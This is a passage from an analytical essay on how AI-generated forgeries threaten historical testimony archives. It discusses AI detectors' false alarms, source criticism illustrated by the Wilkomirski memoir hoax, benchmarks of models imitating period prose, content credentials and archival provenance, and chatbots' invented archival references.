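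Most recorded testimony is transcribed speech, and readers often know it only in translation. No one seems to have tested detectors on such texts, but detectors have wrongly flagged other unusual human writing as AI-generated at high rates. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1 percent of human text in standard tests. On web pages from before 2022, it flagged 4.5 percent of English pages and 28.5 percent of pages that mixed English with another language. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tried five free detectors on Kazakh passages written before ChatGPT, and the worst flagged 81.4 percent of them. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, cites a 2023 test in which seven detectors flagged an average of 61.3 percent of English essays by non-native speakers, but notes that newer detectors may do better.

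If transcribed or translated testimony caused as many false alarms as the old web pages, and the detector still caught 95 percent of the fakes, the results would be:

| Genuine accounts wrongly flagged | Genuine accounts discarded | Genuine share of everything removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 17% |
| 4.5% | 42,750 | 47% |
| 28.5% | 270,750 | 85% |

Ozaman made a similar calculation, also assuming that 5 percent of texts were machine-written. With two of the free detectors, 93 and 97 percent of the flagged texts would come from honest writers. Detectors may also catch fewer fakes in other languages. At the 36 percent rate that Visokay and colleagues measured outside English, 31,850 of the 50,000 fakes would go undetected.

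The losses would also be uneven. Visokay and colleagues noticed that false alarms cluster on particular websites, perhaps because the detector reacts to a site's page template. An archive that presents every interview in the same layout could lose its whole collection. Archives can also cause false alarms by using AI to tidy up transcripts. Even having an AI correct the punctuation could get a survivor's testimony flagged. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), a Pangram detector flagged none of a set of scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but 64 percent of them after an AI had lightly edited them.

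### Using only older text

A developer could do without detectors by using only text from before 2022. A page's stated date is weak evidence of its age because the page's owner can change it, and Pew Research Center found that only 10 to 15 percent of pages include a date in their code. A copy in an old web crawl is better evidence. Common Crawl has many such copies, since 30 of the 71 crawls that Visokay and colleagues used took place before 2022.

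Text from before a cut-off date can still be poor. Ozaman assembled his Kazakh collection from such text, then checked 52 passages himself and accepted only 33. Twelve were broken or cut off, and five read like machine translation, which was common on the web long before chatbots. A cut-off date also does not exclude earlier forgeries by people, such as Wilkomirski's invented childhood.

The main loss is everything that witnesses have recorded and archives have published since the cut-off, including almost all testimony about Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which began in February 2022. Researchers can train specialised models on old texts alone, but a general chatbot needs information about recent events, and the amount of missing material grows every year.

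### Licensing testimony from archives

Developers could also pay archives for their collections. They would then know who gave each account and when, and could include interviews that are not on the open web. Licensing does not remove any fakes, though, and even a large archive is small next to a training corpus. If each of the USC Shoah Foundation's 60,394 testimonies had 15,000 words, the whole collection would come to about 1.2 billion tokens:

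1.2 billion / 15 trillion = 0.008%

That is the collection's share of a corpus the size of Llama 3's. The collection could still matter a great deal for a camp with few other sources, especially if the developer repeated it during training. But Jarvis and colleagues cite research suggesting that models memorise underrepresented material more readily, so a chatbot might reproduce a survivor's words without naming her.

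Archives may also lack witnesses' consent to license their testimony for training. Someone who told her story for teaching and research in 1996 did not agree to let a company train a chatbot on it, and many witnesses are no longer alive to ask. An archive that respects this will have to withhold some interviews. Licensing also favours communities with well-funded archives. Survivors of a massacre that no institution has documented have nothing to license, so the developer may get even more material about events that are already well known.

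### Weighting by provenance

A less drastic method is to keep most accounts but give more weight to those with a documented origin. The developer might show the model each archive page four times and include only half of the pages from unknown sources. Marta's camp has ten genuine pages and twenty fabricated ones, so without weighting, two thirds of the material is fake. If all ten genuine pages come from archives, the fake share becomes:

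(20 × 0.5) / (20 × 0.5 + 10 × 4) = 20%

Suppose, however, that four of the genuine pages are on family websites with no documentation. Fakes then make up 28 percent of the material, and the four family pages drop from 13 percent to under 6 percent. The method underrepresents real witnesses whose relatives published their stories without an archive's help.

A developer could try to estimate whether a page's text is AI-generated from the site's address or the number of links to it, since AI text is rarer on .edu and .gov pages and on well-connected sites. But the least-connected sites also include those of local organisations and individuals, where much family and village history appears. Content credentials could eventually provide better information, but older pages do not have them.

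Provenance can also reduce the number of genuine accounts that detectors wrongly flag. Suppose archives hold 760,000 of the 950,000 genuine accounts in the earlier example, and the developer exempts these from the detector. Even with a false-alarm rate of 28.5 percent, the detector would flag 54,150 genuine accounts instead of 270,750, and would still catch 47,500 fakes. Checking all 101,650 flagged accounts for half an hour each would take about 51,000 hours, or roughly six months for fifty people, which a large AI company could afford. Since people can seldom recognise AI text by reading it, the reviewers would have to find out who the witness was and how the account reached the web.

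## Testing whether a testimony is genuine

Historians use source criticism to find out where a source comes from and how far to believe it. Most of it concerns evidence outside the text, which matters more now that a model can write the text. Suppose a man emails a memorial a scanned typescript dated 1946, in which "Marta" describes the small labour camp from the earlier examples. He says she was his great-aunt.

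### Five checks, in order

An archivist begins with provenance, asking who wrote the typescript, who has kept it since and how it reached the man who sent it. The sender might say that it was in a drawer with his great-aunt's passport and letters, and produce them. If he says that he found the file on a website, the archivist has to ask whoever runs the site the same questions. A record that an archive has held since before 2022 almost certainly does not come from a chatbot, though it may be unreliable for other reasons. Content credentials may accompany a new digital file, but not a typescript from 1946.

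The archivist would next look at the form of the record. After the war, Jewish historical commissions in Poland took statements from thousands of survivors, and these usually give the witness's personal details and the name of the person who wrote the statement down. A court deposition has a case number and a signature, and Boder's recordings contain his questions. A private typescript has none of these features, so the archivist would ask for the original rather than a scan, which hides the paper, the ink and the wear on the typewriter's keys.

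She then compares names, dates and places with records that other people made for other purposes, such as transport lists, prisoner registration cards and post-war lists of displaced persons. Small camps left few files, so Marta's absence from these records proves little. Finding her name is also weak evidence, because anyone can copy a name from an open database. The typescript would be more credible if it named a foreman who appears only in an unpublished court file. A record that puts Marta somewhere else at the time would be the most damaging result.

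An anachronism is a word, object or piece of knowledge that the author could not have had at the time of writing. What counts as one depends on when the author claims to have written. "The Holocaust" is the ordinary term in a survivor's interview from 1995, but it would look suspicious in a typescript dated 1946 because the word took on that meaning later. The archivist would also have to rule out the possibility that a translator had modernised the text.

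If the witness is alive, somebody should question her. An interviewer can ask about things the text leaves out and come back to them a month later. Marta is supposedly dead, so only the great-nephew can answer, and he can describe only how he got the typescript.

### The memoir of Binjamin Wilkomirski

The best-known false testimony of the Holocaust failed nearly all these checks, but it took years for anyone to carry them out. *Fragments: Memories of a Childhood, 1939–1948* appeared in Germany in August 1995 under the name Binjamin Wilkomirski. The narrator sees a man who may be his father killed in Riga, hides on a Polish farm, survives Majdanek and a second camp, and reaches Switzerland from a Jewish orphanage in Kraków. Reviewers called the book a classic. It won prizes in several countries, and both Yad Vashem and the Holocaust museum in Washington recorded the author's testimony, according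 to Peeters (2018), in *Traumatisme ou mensonge ?*

Before publication, the Swiss journalist Hanno Helbling warned the publisher, Suhrkamp, that the author was really called Bruno Dössekker and that parts of the story did not fit his age. When Suhrkamp asked the author to explain, he sent an extract from a birth certificate and said that the authorities had given him a false identity. Suhrkamp published the book after his therapist and Lea Balint vouched for him. Balint, who ran an Israeli office that traced Jewish children with lost identities, was sure that he had lived in the Kraków orphanage because he knew people and details that she thought he could not have known otherwise.

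Three years after publication, in August 1998, the Swiss writer Daniel Ganzfried published what he had found in the records. Lappin (1999), in *The Boy Who Had Two Lives*, followed up his work, and together they established most of the author's early life:

| Date | What Swiss records show |
|---|---|
| 12 February 1941 | Yvonne Grosjean, who was unmarried, gives birth to Bruno in Biel |
| 20 March 1945 | Bruno arrives at a children's home in Adelboden |
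| 13 October 1945 | The home hands him over to the Dössekkers, a wealthy couple in Zurich |
| 1947 | He starts school in Zurich |
| 4 October 1957 | The Dössekkers legally adopt him |

The author replied that all these papers belonged to another boy, whom the Dössekkers had taken in before him and whose identity they then gave him. This was hard to disprove. Some Jewish children had survived under false names, and a Swiss welfare organisation had taken Gypsy children from their parents and renamed them. More documents about Bruno Grosjean could not settle the matter, because the author could say they all described the other boy. A DNA test could have settled it, but he refused to be compared with Yvonne Grosjean's brother.

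Lappin also looked for people who could place him in Kraków. None of the former orphanage residents she reached remembered him, nor did a carer named in the book. "Mila", the girl who comforts him in the book, was apparently a real person he had known in Zurich as an adult. Red Cross records showed that she had spent the war in hiding, not in a camp. He had admitted this in a fax to a friend in July 1994, a year before the book came out. Lappin suspected that he had first heard about the orphanage from her, which would explain the details that convinced Balint.

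Other confirmations failed in the same way. The book describes a "Frau Grosz" who brings the boy to Switzerland, and supporters cited a woman in New York whose mother had been called Gross and had often visited the orphanage. When Lappin telephoned the woman, she said her mother could not possibly have left Poland at the time. Yet the author had asked for the mother's photograph and "recognised" her. An Israeli survivor, Yaakov Maroco, had lost a small son called Binjamin at Majdanek and hoped the author was that boy. A DNA test showed they were not related, but television crews still filmed their reunion in April 1995.

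Historians found problems in the text itself. Raul Hilberg, a leading historian of the Holocaust, read it for the newspaper *Die Zeit* and called several passages highly improbable or impossible. According to Peeters, he considered the partisan bands and German tanks in Poland an obvious invention. The German woman who fetches the boy from the farm wears a uniform that female guards wore only inside the camps. She also speaks of "Majdanek", although the Germans always called that camp Lublin.

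In April 1999 the author's literary agent, Eva Koralnik, hired the Zurich historian Stefan Maechler to investigate. Maliszewski's *A Holocaust Fantasy* describes how Maechler had access to all the records and the cooperation of everyone involved, including the author. In *The Wilkomirski Affair*, Maechler drew on hundreds of documents and interviews in seven countries. He confirmed Ganzfried's account and found the sources of some of the scenes. Bond's *Troubling the life narrative* (2018) reports that before Adelboden, Bruno had lived with a foster family on a Swiss farm, where the foster mother's rages terrified him. In the author's book, a harsh farmer's wife hides the boy in Poland. The author had apparently moved a real memory to another country and an earlier date.

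Suhrkamp withdrew its hardback copies in October 1999. Schocken, the American publisher, had seen a draft of Maechler's report and stopped printing and advertising the book in early November, after selling about 35,000 copies, according to Publishers Weekly's *Schocken Books Cancels Fake Holocaust Memoir* (1999). The city of Zurich later took back a prize but let the author keep the 6,000 francs, as Swissinfo's *Zurich withdraws literary award* reports. In 2001, experts compared the author's DNA with that of another child of Bruno's biological father and the samples matched, but the author still maintained that he was Wilkomirski.

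Maechler's inquiry took about half a year, but the book stayed on sale for more than four years. Maliszewski thinks that reverence for the subject kept critics from voicing their doubts. After Ganzfried's article, some survivors' groups criticised Ganzfried rather than the author because they feared that he was helping deniers. The author's manner was also persuasive. Lappin talked with him for nearly eight hours, saw him tremble and weep, and left convinced that he had been in the camps. She changed her mind because of the records. He may also have convinced himself. In *Wilkomirski the victim*, Maechler (2001) examines how conversations and widely shared images of the Holocaust helped form the author's memories. Questioning a sincere person can therefore fail to expose a false story, which is one reason questioning comes last in the procedure.

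Investigators could show where the author had been when he claimed to be in Majdanek, because he was really Bruno Grosjean, who had a mother, an uncle, a school and a file in Biel. If a model invented Marta, there is no real person to trace. An archivist can establish that nothing supports the typescript, but may never be able to prove it false.

### The survivor who remembered four chimneys

Historians should not reject every testimony that contains factual errors, even given Hilberg's objections. Dori Laub, the psychiatrist whose own testimony began the Fortunoff archive, described a case that shows why. In October 1944, prisoners whom the SS forced to work in the crematoria at Auschwitz revolted and set one of the buildings on fire. A woman who had witnessed the revolt said in a videotaped interview, "we saw four chimneys going up in flames, exploding". Historians who watched the tape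 objected that only one chimney had been destroyed. They argued that her memory was unreliable, so nobody could trust her account, and that deniers would use the mistake to discredit everything else. Laub disagreed because he thought she was testifying to something larger than the number of chimneys, the fact that prisoners at Auschwitz had risen up at all.

*Testimony and Truth after Auschwitz* (2009) goes further and treats factual and testimonial truth as fundamentally different. It bases testimonial truth on a duty to respect the memory of the dead, not on accuracy. That is too generous for historians, because Wilkomirski's defenders could have claimed testimonial truth for his book. Readers found it moving, and he seems to have suffered as a child. But he had no connection with the events, whereas the woman who gave the wrong number had been in the camp, and the revolt she described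 took place.

Errors are therefore only useful as evidence if invented accounts contain them more often than genuine ones. Frightened people overestimate numbers, so a real witness might report four chimneys instead of one. A model that had learned from the standard histories might well have given the correct number. Hilberg's objection to the uniform is stronger, since it is harder to see how a boy who had been there could come to remember it. But without the papers from Biel, that objection would not have been enough to show that the account was invented.

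### Forgeries that confirm one another

When a witness makes mistakes, historians look for other sources that agree with her, but forgers can supply those too. In *On the Horizon* (2022), Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, warned of "compositional deepfakes", sets of fabricated items released over time and combined with real events to form a persuasive false history. In Marta's case, a forger might follow the great-nephew's typescript with a letter from a fellow prisoner on a genealogy forum, a scanned page from a camp doctor's notebook and a cutting from a local newspaper, all mentioning her. A historian who finds these items separately may feel that she has discovered the connection herself.

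Something similar happened on a small scale with Wilkomirski, who claimed to have known a woman called Laura Grabowski in the camps. She turned out to be an American impostor who had earlier published invented memories of satanic abuse under another name. Each could point to the other as a fellow survivor.

The value of a confirmation can be put into numbers. Suppose the archivist thinks that Marta's typescript is as likely to be genuine as false, which is odds of 1 to 1. She then finds a confirmation that would turn up four times as often if the typescript were genuine as if it were false. This multiplies the odds in its favour by four. If she finds three such confirmations and they are independent of one another, the odds become:

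1 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

That is a probability of 98.5 percent. But if all three come from one source, such as a single informant or forger, the second and third add nothing, and the odds are no better than 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

Usually the archivist will not know which situation she is in. Suppose each confirmation turns up 80 percent of the time for a genuine testimony and 20 percent of the time for a false one, which gives the same ratio of four. Suppose also that, if the typescript is false, there is some chance that a forger manufactured all three. With a 10 percent chance of this, the probability of finding three confirmations for a false typescript is:

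0.9 × 0.2³ + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.107

For a genuine one it is 0.8³, or 0.512. Dividing the second figure by the first gives odds of only 4.8 to 1. The same calculation for other values shows how fast the benefit disappears:

| Chance that the forger of a false typescript also made the confirmations | Odds that the typescript is genuine | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 1% | 29 to 1 | 97% |
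| 10% | 4.8 to 1 | 83% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 50% |

Before 2022, inventing a letter, a notebook and a newspaper cutting took skill and time, so historians could reasonably treat the chance that someone had done so for an obscure witness as close to zero. They can no longer assume this, so agreement between sources is much weaker evidence than it was, and it is more important to find out where each source came from.

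The safest confirmation comes from sources that a forger could not have accessed. A court file that an archive catalogued in 1965 and never put online is independent of a typescript that surfaced in 2026, provided that nobody with access to the file wrote the typescript. Three posts on three websites, however, may all come from one person. Independent accounts that agree strengthen one another, as the overlapping accounts in the Oneg Shabbat archive do.

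### How well models write as people of the past

If models imitated the style of earlier periods badly, historians could catch many fakes by reading them. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested this in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, using passages from English-language books published between 1905 and 1914. They gave GPT-4o a passage and the book's date and asked it to continue in the same style. A smaller model, which they had trained to guess when a text was published, placed most of the continuations in the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help.

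The team compared these results with GPT-1914, a small model (774 million parameters) trained only on books from 1880 to 1914 (26.5 billion tokens). Its writing was less coherent than GPT-4o's but much closer to that of the period. On a scale where 0 means the guessed dates have the same distribution for generated passages as for real ones, GPT-1914 scored 0.006 and GPT-4o scored 0.31 or higher. Further training a modern model on prose from the period lowered its score to 0.002.

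Human readers were harder to satisfy. The researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people understood differently at the time, such as Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, or the disease beriberi, which doctors often blamed on a fungus. Models answered questions based on these passages. Expert readers then saw four unlabelled answers to each question, three by models and one from the period, and tried to pick the real one:

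| Source of the answer | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Book from 1905–1914 | 56% |
| GPT-4o-mini with further training on the period | 30% |
| GPT-4o | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% |

The experts did much better than the 25 percent they would have achieved by guessing, but they were still wrong almost half the time.

Models have since improved a great deal. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026) presents a benchmark of 866 questions covering English-language writing from 1831 to 1930. The correct answers come from 187 texts of the period, including diaries, letters and trial records, but not works by famous authors, which models might have memorised. Each question describes a setting, such as what a theosophical magazine in New York might have written in 1903 about the fate of the soul after death.

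Some questions test knowledge or require the model to fill a gap in a text. The hardest require it to write a passage or a line of dialogue that fits the setting. Another AI model then compares the answer with the real passage and with several wrong or partly right alternatives. These comparisons place the answer on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Two more models judge style. One estimates the date of the writing, and the other scores how closely it resembles authentic human prose, with 100 meaning that the model cannot tell them apart.

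| Model | Fit with the setting | Error in apparent date | Resemblance to human prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 26.0 | 79 years too late | 5.7 |
| Talkie 1930, trained on text up to 1930 | 32.9 | 13 years too late | 32.1 |
| GPT-4.1 (2025) | 44.0 | 28 years too late | 11.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.6 | 7 years too late | 24.0 |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | 71.7 | 7 years too late | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 71.4 | 4 years too late | 23.7 |

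In two years, models went from sounding nearly eighty years too modern to being off by about four, so the apparent date of a text's vocabulary will rarely reveal that a model wrote it. Models still exaggerate, though. Underwood and colleagues found that they overplay whatever seems old-fashioned about a period, so characters in novels say "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women become excessively pious. An answer can also show too much foresight. Asked for the view of an American army engineer in 1861, one model predicted too confidently that rifled guns would replace older cannon.

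None of this tested testimony directly. The benchmark is limited to short English passages by types of writers rather than named individuals, and it stops in 1930. A fabricated survivor's account in Yiddish or Polish might be easier to recognise, since models have less text to learn from, or harder, since fewer experts can read it. Modern interviews and memoirs pose a different problem, because a fake dated to 1995 does not have to sound old.

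### What experts and detectors can add

Experts find it much easier to compare texts than to judge one by itself. In the 2025 study, three experts first read single passages and decided whether a writer in 1914 could plausibly have produced each one. They agreed with one another 79 percent of the time, but because they called most passages plausible, that is only moderately better than chance. All three found the task very difficult and often had to look things up. For Chronologic, pairs of human judges chose the better of two answers and agreed in two thirds of cases, though the researchers had deliberately included many close ones. An archivist should therefore read Marta's typescript beside several undoubtedly genuine accounts from the same region and year, and ask someone who knows such accounts well to do the same.

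An expert's reputation is a poor substitute for this kind of comparison. In 1983 the British historian Hugh Trevor-Roper declared the forged Hitler diaries genuine, partly because there were so many of them (Index on Censorship, *History is being written by the AI victors*, 2025). He assumed that nobody would bother to forge dozens of volumes. Today a large quantity of text is not evidence of effort, because AI can generate it quickly.

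AI models can be good critics of AI writing. In Chronologic, reasoning models that had written a poor answer recognised the real passage as better 71 to 84 percent of the time when they saw the two together. In an informal test, Claude Opus 5 picked out an invented sentence about a dress from an 1871 ladies' magazine because a fashion writer would have named the fabric and the type of sleeve. Unlike a detector's percentage, such an explanation gives the archivist something to check in other magazines.

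How much a detector's flag is worth as evidence depends on how often it also flags genuine texts of the same kind. If a detector catches 95 percent of fakes, a flag multiplies the odds of forgery by 95 at the lowest false-alarm rate discussed earlier (1 percent), but by only 3.3 at the highest (28.5 percent). An archivist cannot know which figure is closer for Marta's typescript. Underwood and colleagues built a classifier specifically for period prose that correctly classified 88 percent of new passages, but they advise against giving its scores much weight because further training easily raises a model's score.

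Detectors are therefore most useful for deciding what to examine first. An archive with a thousand new donations could begin with those a detector flags, as long as it doesn't reject anything for that reason alone.

### Forgery is old, but checking is slow

Some historians think AI forgeries pose no fundamentally new problem. The Oxford historian Peter Frankopan told Index on Censorship that the idea of "lots of forgeries is as old as writing systems", and that historians need the right skills and the discipline to ask the right questions. Abe Gibson, writing about deepfake videos for the American Historical Association (2021), pointed out that people had wrongly expected both the printing press and photography to destroy trust in evidence and testimony. He thought historians could use their usual research skills to check a video's provenance, but wondered whether they would believe their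 own reassurances.

The Wilkomirski case partly supports this view. Investigators exposed him by reading files and making telephone calls, and the same methods would work on a false memoir written by a model, but they are slow because people have to carry them out. The Indian historian Aanchal Malhotra, who has written about Partition, told Index on Censorship that the scale frightens her. Romila Thapar, a historian of ancient India, predicts "massive forging of many documents" in support of nationalist versions of the past, and fears that proving every find authentic would make archaeology absurdly expensive.

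The difference in speed is easy to estimate. A model could write the 55,000 accounts of the earlier example in a little over four hours. If a historian spent one eight-hour day checking each of them, the work would take:

55,000 × 8 = 440,000 hours

At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 220 years for one person. Maechler needed about six months for a single book.

Historians can, however, decline to use any testimony whose origin nobody can document, rather than disprove every account, and closely examine only the testimonies on which an argument depends. If checking an account for a documented origin takes five minutes, sorting all 55,000 would take about 4,600 hours, or a little over two years of full-time work for one person. The profession will probably take this approach, which places the burden of proof on whoever offers the testimony.

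The rule can harm genuine witnesses who have no papers. If Marta had been real, and her great-nephew had thrown away the passport and the letters, a historian could have dismissed her in five minutes. The rule also does little for readers outside the profession. In 1921 a correspondent of *The Times* of London showed that the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, a supposed record of a Jewish plot, was a forgery copied largely from an older French satire. Historians have not treated it as genuine since, but antisemites still circulate it more than a century later.

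## Proving the origin of genuine records and labelling synthetic ones

Historians can set aside testimony of unknown origin only if archives have documented where the rest came from. The best time to document a record's origin is when it arrives and the donor can still answer questions. Platforms and AI companies can help by labelling AI-generated text and images.

### What an archive records at intake

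Suppose Hanna, a real prisoner in the small camp from the earlier examples, was recorded on a cassette in 1987 telling her son her story, and he now gives the cassette to a memorial. The archivist writes down his name, the date, where the cassette has been since 1987 and what use he permits. She also keeps the cassette, because experts can examine the tape's age and wear.

When a technician makes a digital copy of a recording, software computes a checksum, or hash, which is a number calculated from every part of the file. A common method, SHA-256, gives one of about 10⁷⁷ possible numbers, and altering a single word of the recording gives a completely different one. If the archive repeats the calculation years later and gets the same number, the file has not changed. The archive has to store the number away from the file, since someone who can replace both can hide a change.

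Archives did all this before generative AI. Murray and Sternfeld (2026), in *Content Authenticity and Provenance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that they must now also record what AI has done to a file. Their white paper for libraries, archives and museums comes from a working group that the Library of Congress started in January 2025. The group released it in February 2026, and the Library published it on its own blog in April. Murray and Sternfeld want documentation at three stages: when someone creates a record, when anyone changes it, and when a reader opens it. For Hanna's cassette, the archive might keep the following:

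| Item | What the archive records about it |
|---|---|
| Cassette | Donor, date of arrival, earlier owners, permitted uses |
| Full digital copy | Machine, software, technician, date, fingerprint |
| Copy with background noise removed by AI | Tool, settings, altered passages, link to the full copy |
| AI transcript | Model, person who corrected it, doubtful words |

The AI versions are separate files and never replace the full copy, so a later historian who suspects that the noise filter removed a word can listen to the original audio.

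The white paper leaves the details to each institution. Its four recommendations are to fund research, work with other institutions, press companies and standards bodies for what archives need, and publish results quickly, including failures. More practical advice should come from the Society of American Archivists. *Establish the AI Task Force (AITF)* (Clemens, Diaz and colleagues, 2026), written for the society's May 2026 council meeting, provides for a task force of fifteen members, most serving two years, and estimates the staff time needed at 20 hours a year. The task force would issue a statement of values within six months and recommend training within a year. Guidance on dealing with donors and describing records would follow within 22 months, or by about March 2028 if the count began in May. Small archives will therefore receive many donations before they receive the guidance.

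### How a content credential is signed and checked

An archive's own records do little to help someone who finds Hanna's recording on another website. Murray and Sternfeld write that "repository-centric provenance does not travel well", because platforms often strip the accompanying data and a new copy may no longer match the stored fingerprint. Content credentials are meant to solve this by attaching information about a recording's origin to the file itself. The standard for these credentials comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which has more than 500 members, including large technology companies.

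To make a credential, the archive's software collects statements about the file, such as who digitised it and when. It adds the file's fingerprint, computes a second fingerprint from the whole bundle, and signs that with a private key, a secret number that only the archive holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. One widely used method, RSA, works by raising numbers to a power and keeping the remainder after division. In a toy example, the fingerprint is 4, the private key is 7 and the public key consists of the numbers 3 and 33:

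Signing: 4⁷ = 16,384, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33

Checking: 16³ = 4,096, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 33

The archive publishes 16 as its signature. A reader's software turns it back into 4, which matches the fingerprint. With numbers this small, a forger could work out the private key in seconds, so real RSA keys replace 33 with a number of more than 600 digits.

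The reader also needs to know whose key it is, so a company that has checked the archive's identity issues a certificate linking the public key to the archive's name. The software then recalculates the file's fingerprint, tests the signature and checks whether the certificate's issuer is on its list of trusted issuers.

Suppose a forger replaces a guard's name in Hanna's recording. The fingerprint no longer matches, so the first check fails. If he puts the new fingerprint into the bundle, the signature check fails. He can also discard the credential and sign the altered file with his own certificate. Every check may then succeed, but the credential will carry his name, or that of a company he has set up, not the memorial's. A reader who sees a green tick and doesn't check the name can still be fooled.

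Credentials can also describe what AI has changed. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) explains how to mark a file as generated by a model, enhanced by AI, captured by a device or edited by a person. The mark can apply to part of a file, such as an audio segment or particular paragraphs, and can name the model and record how much a person supervised it. For example, the memorial could sign Hanna's transcript with a credential stating that a person checked the text and that AI wrote only the opening summary.

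### What a valid credential leaves open

A valid credential shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. Murray and Sternfeld stress, in slides for an April 2026 seminar, that authenticity in this sense does not mean the content is factually correct. If credentials had existed in the 1990s, Yad Vashem and the Holocaust museum in Washington could have signed their recordings of Binjamin Wilkomirski, and the recordings would have passed every check, because they did show him telling his story to those institutions. Likewise, a phone that signs its photographs can validly sign a picture of Marta's forged typescript.

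A missing credential proves even less, because credentials can be lost when someone screenshots or photocopies a record, or pastes a few sentences of it into an email. Text is especially easy to separate from its file, since anyone can retype Hanna's testimony word for word without copying any of the data attached to it.

Credentials can also reveal details that a witness may need to hide, such as the creator's name, the time, the device and the coordinates. Murray and Sternfeld warn that such details can cause harm once they leave the archive. A woman describing a massacre from a town the perpetrators still control should not have her location attached to the video. The archive could keep her identity and location in its closed records and sign the public copy under its own name.

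When an archivist blacks out names in a testimony, its origin is harder to prove because the redacted copy has a different fingerprint from the original. Potter, Brador and Murray (2025) report in *New Community of Practice for Exploring Content Provenance and Authenticity* that the Library of Congress group lists this problem among its open questions. An archive can sign the redacted copy as a new file and note which original it comes from, but outsiders then have to trust that the black bars hide only names.

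Finally, someone has to maintain the system for decades, because certificates expire and signing methods can become insecure as computers improve. Murray and Sternfeld note that an archive may lose the ability to check its own files if a vendor does all the work. A village archive with one part-time employee could reasonably start with fingerprints and a written custody record, which cost little, and leave signing to a regional partner.

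### Doubts about older recordings

Nearly all existing testimony dates from before content credentials. The Global Authentic Memory Initiative (GAMI), a German nonprofit, argues that once certified files become normal, people will dismiss uncertified ones by default. A sceptic could then cast doubt on a recording that an archive has held for decades just by saying it "could be AI-generated".

Such doubts would be partly reasonable. Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 accounts are fake, that archives sign a growing share *s* of the 950 genuine ones, and that they never sign a fake. The share of fakes among the unsigned accounts is then:

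50 / (50 + 950 × (1 − s))

| Genuine accounts signed | Fakes among the unsigned |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 99% | 84% |

Each time an archive signs another genuine account, a stranger who judges accounts by their signatures has more reason to doubt the genuine ones still unsigned, even though nothing about them has changed. The last accounts left unsigned will probably be those in family homes and in poor or war-damaged countries.

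Archives can slow this down by signing the records they already hold. GAMI is building software for signing them. Three students at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, Pablo Toussaint, Florimon Poisson and Rosa Bauer, founded it in November 2025, according to LMU's *Fighting Deepfakes*. In October 2026 it received €300,000 from Google's charitable arm, Google.org, and €100,000 from the German government's commissioner for culture. *Google.org und Bundesregierung fördern Schutz vor KI-Fälschungen* (Hesse, 2026) describes a proof that combines a fingerprint of the file, a timestamp and the institution's signature. GAMI has already run pilot projects with the Dachau and Flossenbürg memorials.

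The timestamp proves only that a file existed by a certain date. If a memorial registers Hanna's recording in December 2026, nobody can later claim that a model from 2030 made it, but a model from 2026 could have. The memorial therefore also needs evidence that the recording is older, such as an expert's report on the age of the tape or a letter from the 1990s in which the son mentions the recording. It should also sign a precise statement, such as that it received the cassette from the son in 2026, rather than simply declare the recording authentic. For recordings it has held for decades, it can point to its own paperwork, such as an accession register from 1991 or a catalogue printed in 2005.

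GAMI also says that archives must do this work soon or they will be unable to restore trust in existing material. That seems too strong, and GAMI has an interest in saying it because it offers the remedy. Cassettes and paper registers will still have value as evidence after that point. But delay makes the work harder, because people who remember how a collection arrived retire or die, and each new generation of models increases what sceptics can plausibly claim is fake.

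Google.org hopes to help build infrastructure for thousands of institutions. Split among 2,000 of them, the €400,000 grant would come to €200 each, so it may pay for shared software but would hardly cover the labour of checking old custody records.

Archives can also keep copies of one another's fingerprints. In Project ARCHANGEL (2017 to 2019), Britain's National Archives and its partners stored fingerprints on a blockchain, a ledger of which every participant holds a copy. A dishonest employee at one archive therefore could not replace a file and its fingerprint without the others noticing. The method worked, but the trial covered at most 256 minutes of video, and every participant needed staff and equipment to run it. Starling Lab, a project of Stanford University and the USC Shoah Foundation, is trying something similar with about 56,000 Holocaust testimonies.

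### Requests for records that never existed

AI also creates work for archives when people look for records it has invented. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs one of the world's most used research archives, warns in its *Important notice* that chatbots make up catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even entire platforms. Vergano's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives two examples of sources that don't exist, the *Journal of International Relief* and the International Humanitarian Digital Repository.

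The Library of Virginia estimates that ChatGPT now writes 15 percent of the reference questions it receives by email, though the library has not explained how it recognises AI-written messages. Only some of these questions contain invented references, but each invented reference can take a long time to check. A librarian can search catalogues around the world for a published book and soon be fairly sure that it does not exist, but a letter may survive in a single copy, in a box catalogued only as "correspondence, 1943–45". Sarah Falls, who oversees the library's services to researchers, told Vergano that staff have far more trouble ruling out the existence of a one-of-a-kind document.

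Suppose a library receives 1,000 questions by email in a year. At the Virginia rate, AI would write 150 of them. If a third of those cited an invented record and each took two hours to check, staff would spend 100 hours looking for records that don't exist. The Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to check their sources first and to disclose any that came from AI. It will probably also limit the time that staff spend on verification. These measures are sensible, but they could hurt, for example, a survivor's granddaughter who gives a garbled reference to a real document.

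Invented references can also make people distrust archives. The Red Cross points out that a failed search does not mean it is withholding information. If a chatbot has told someone that a file proves or disproves a massacre, they may suspect a cover-up when an archivist cannot find it.

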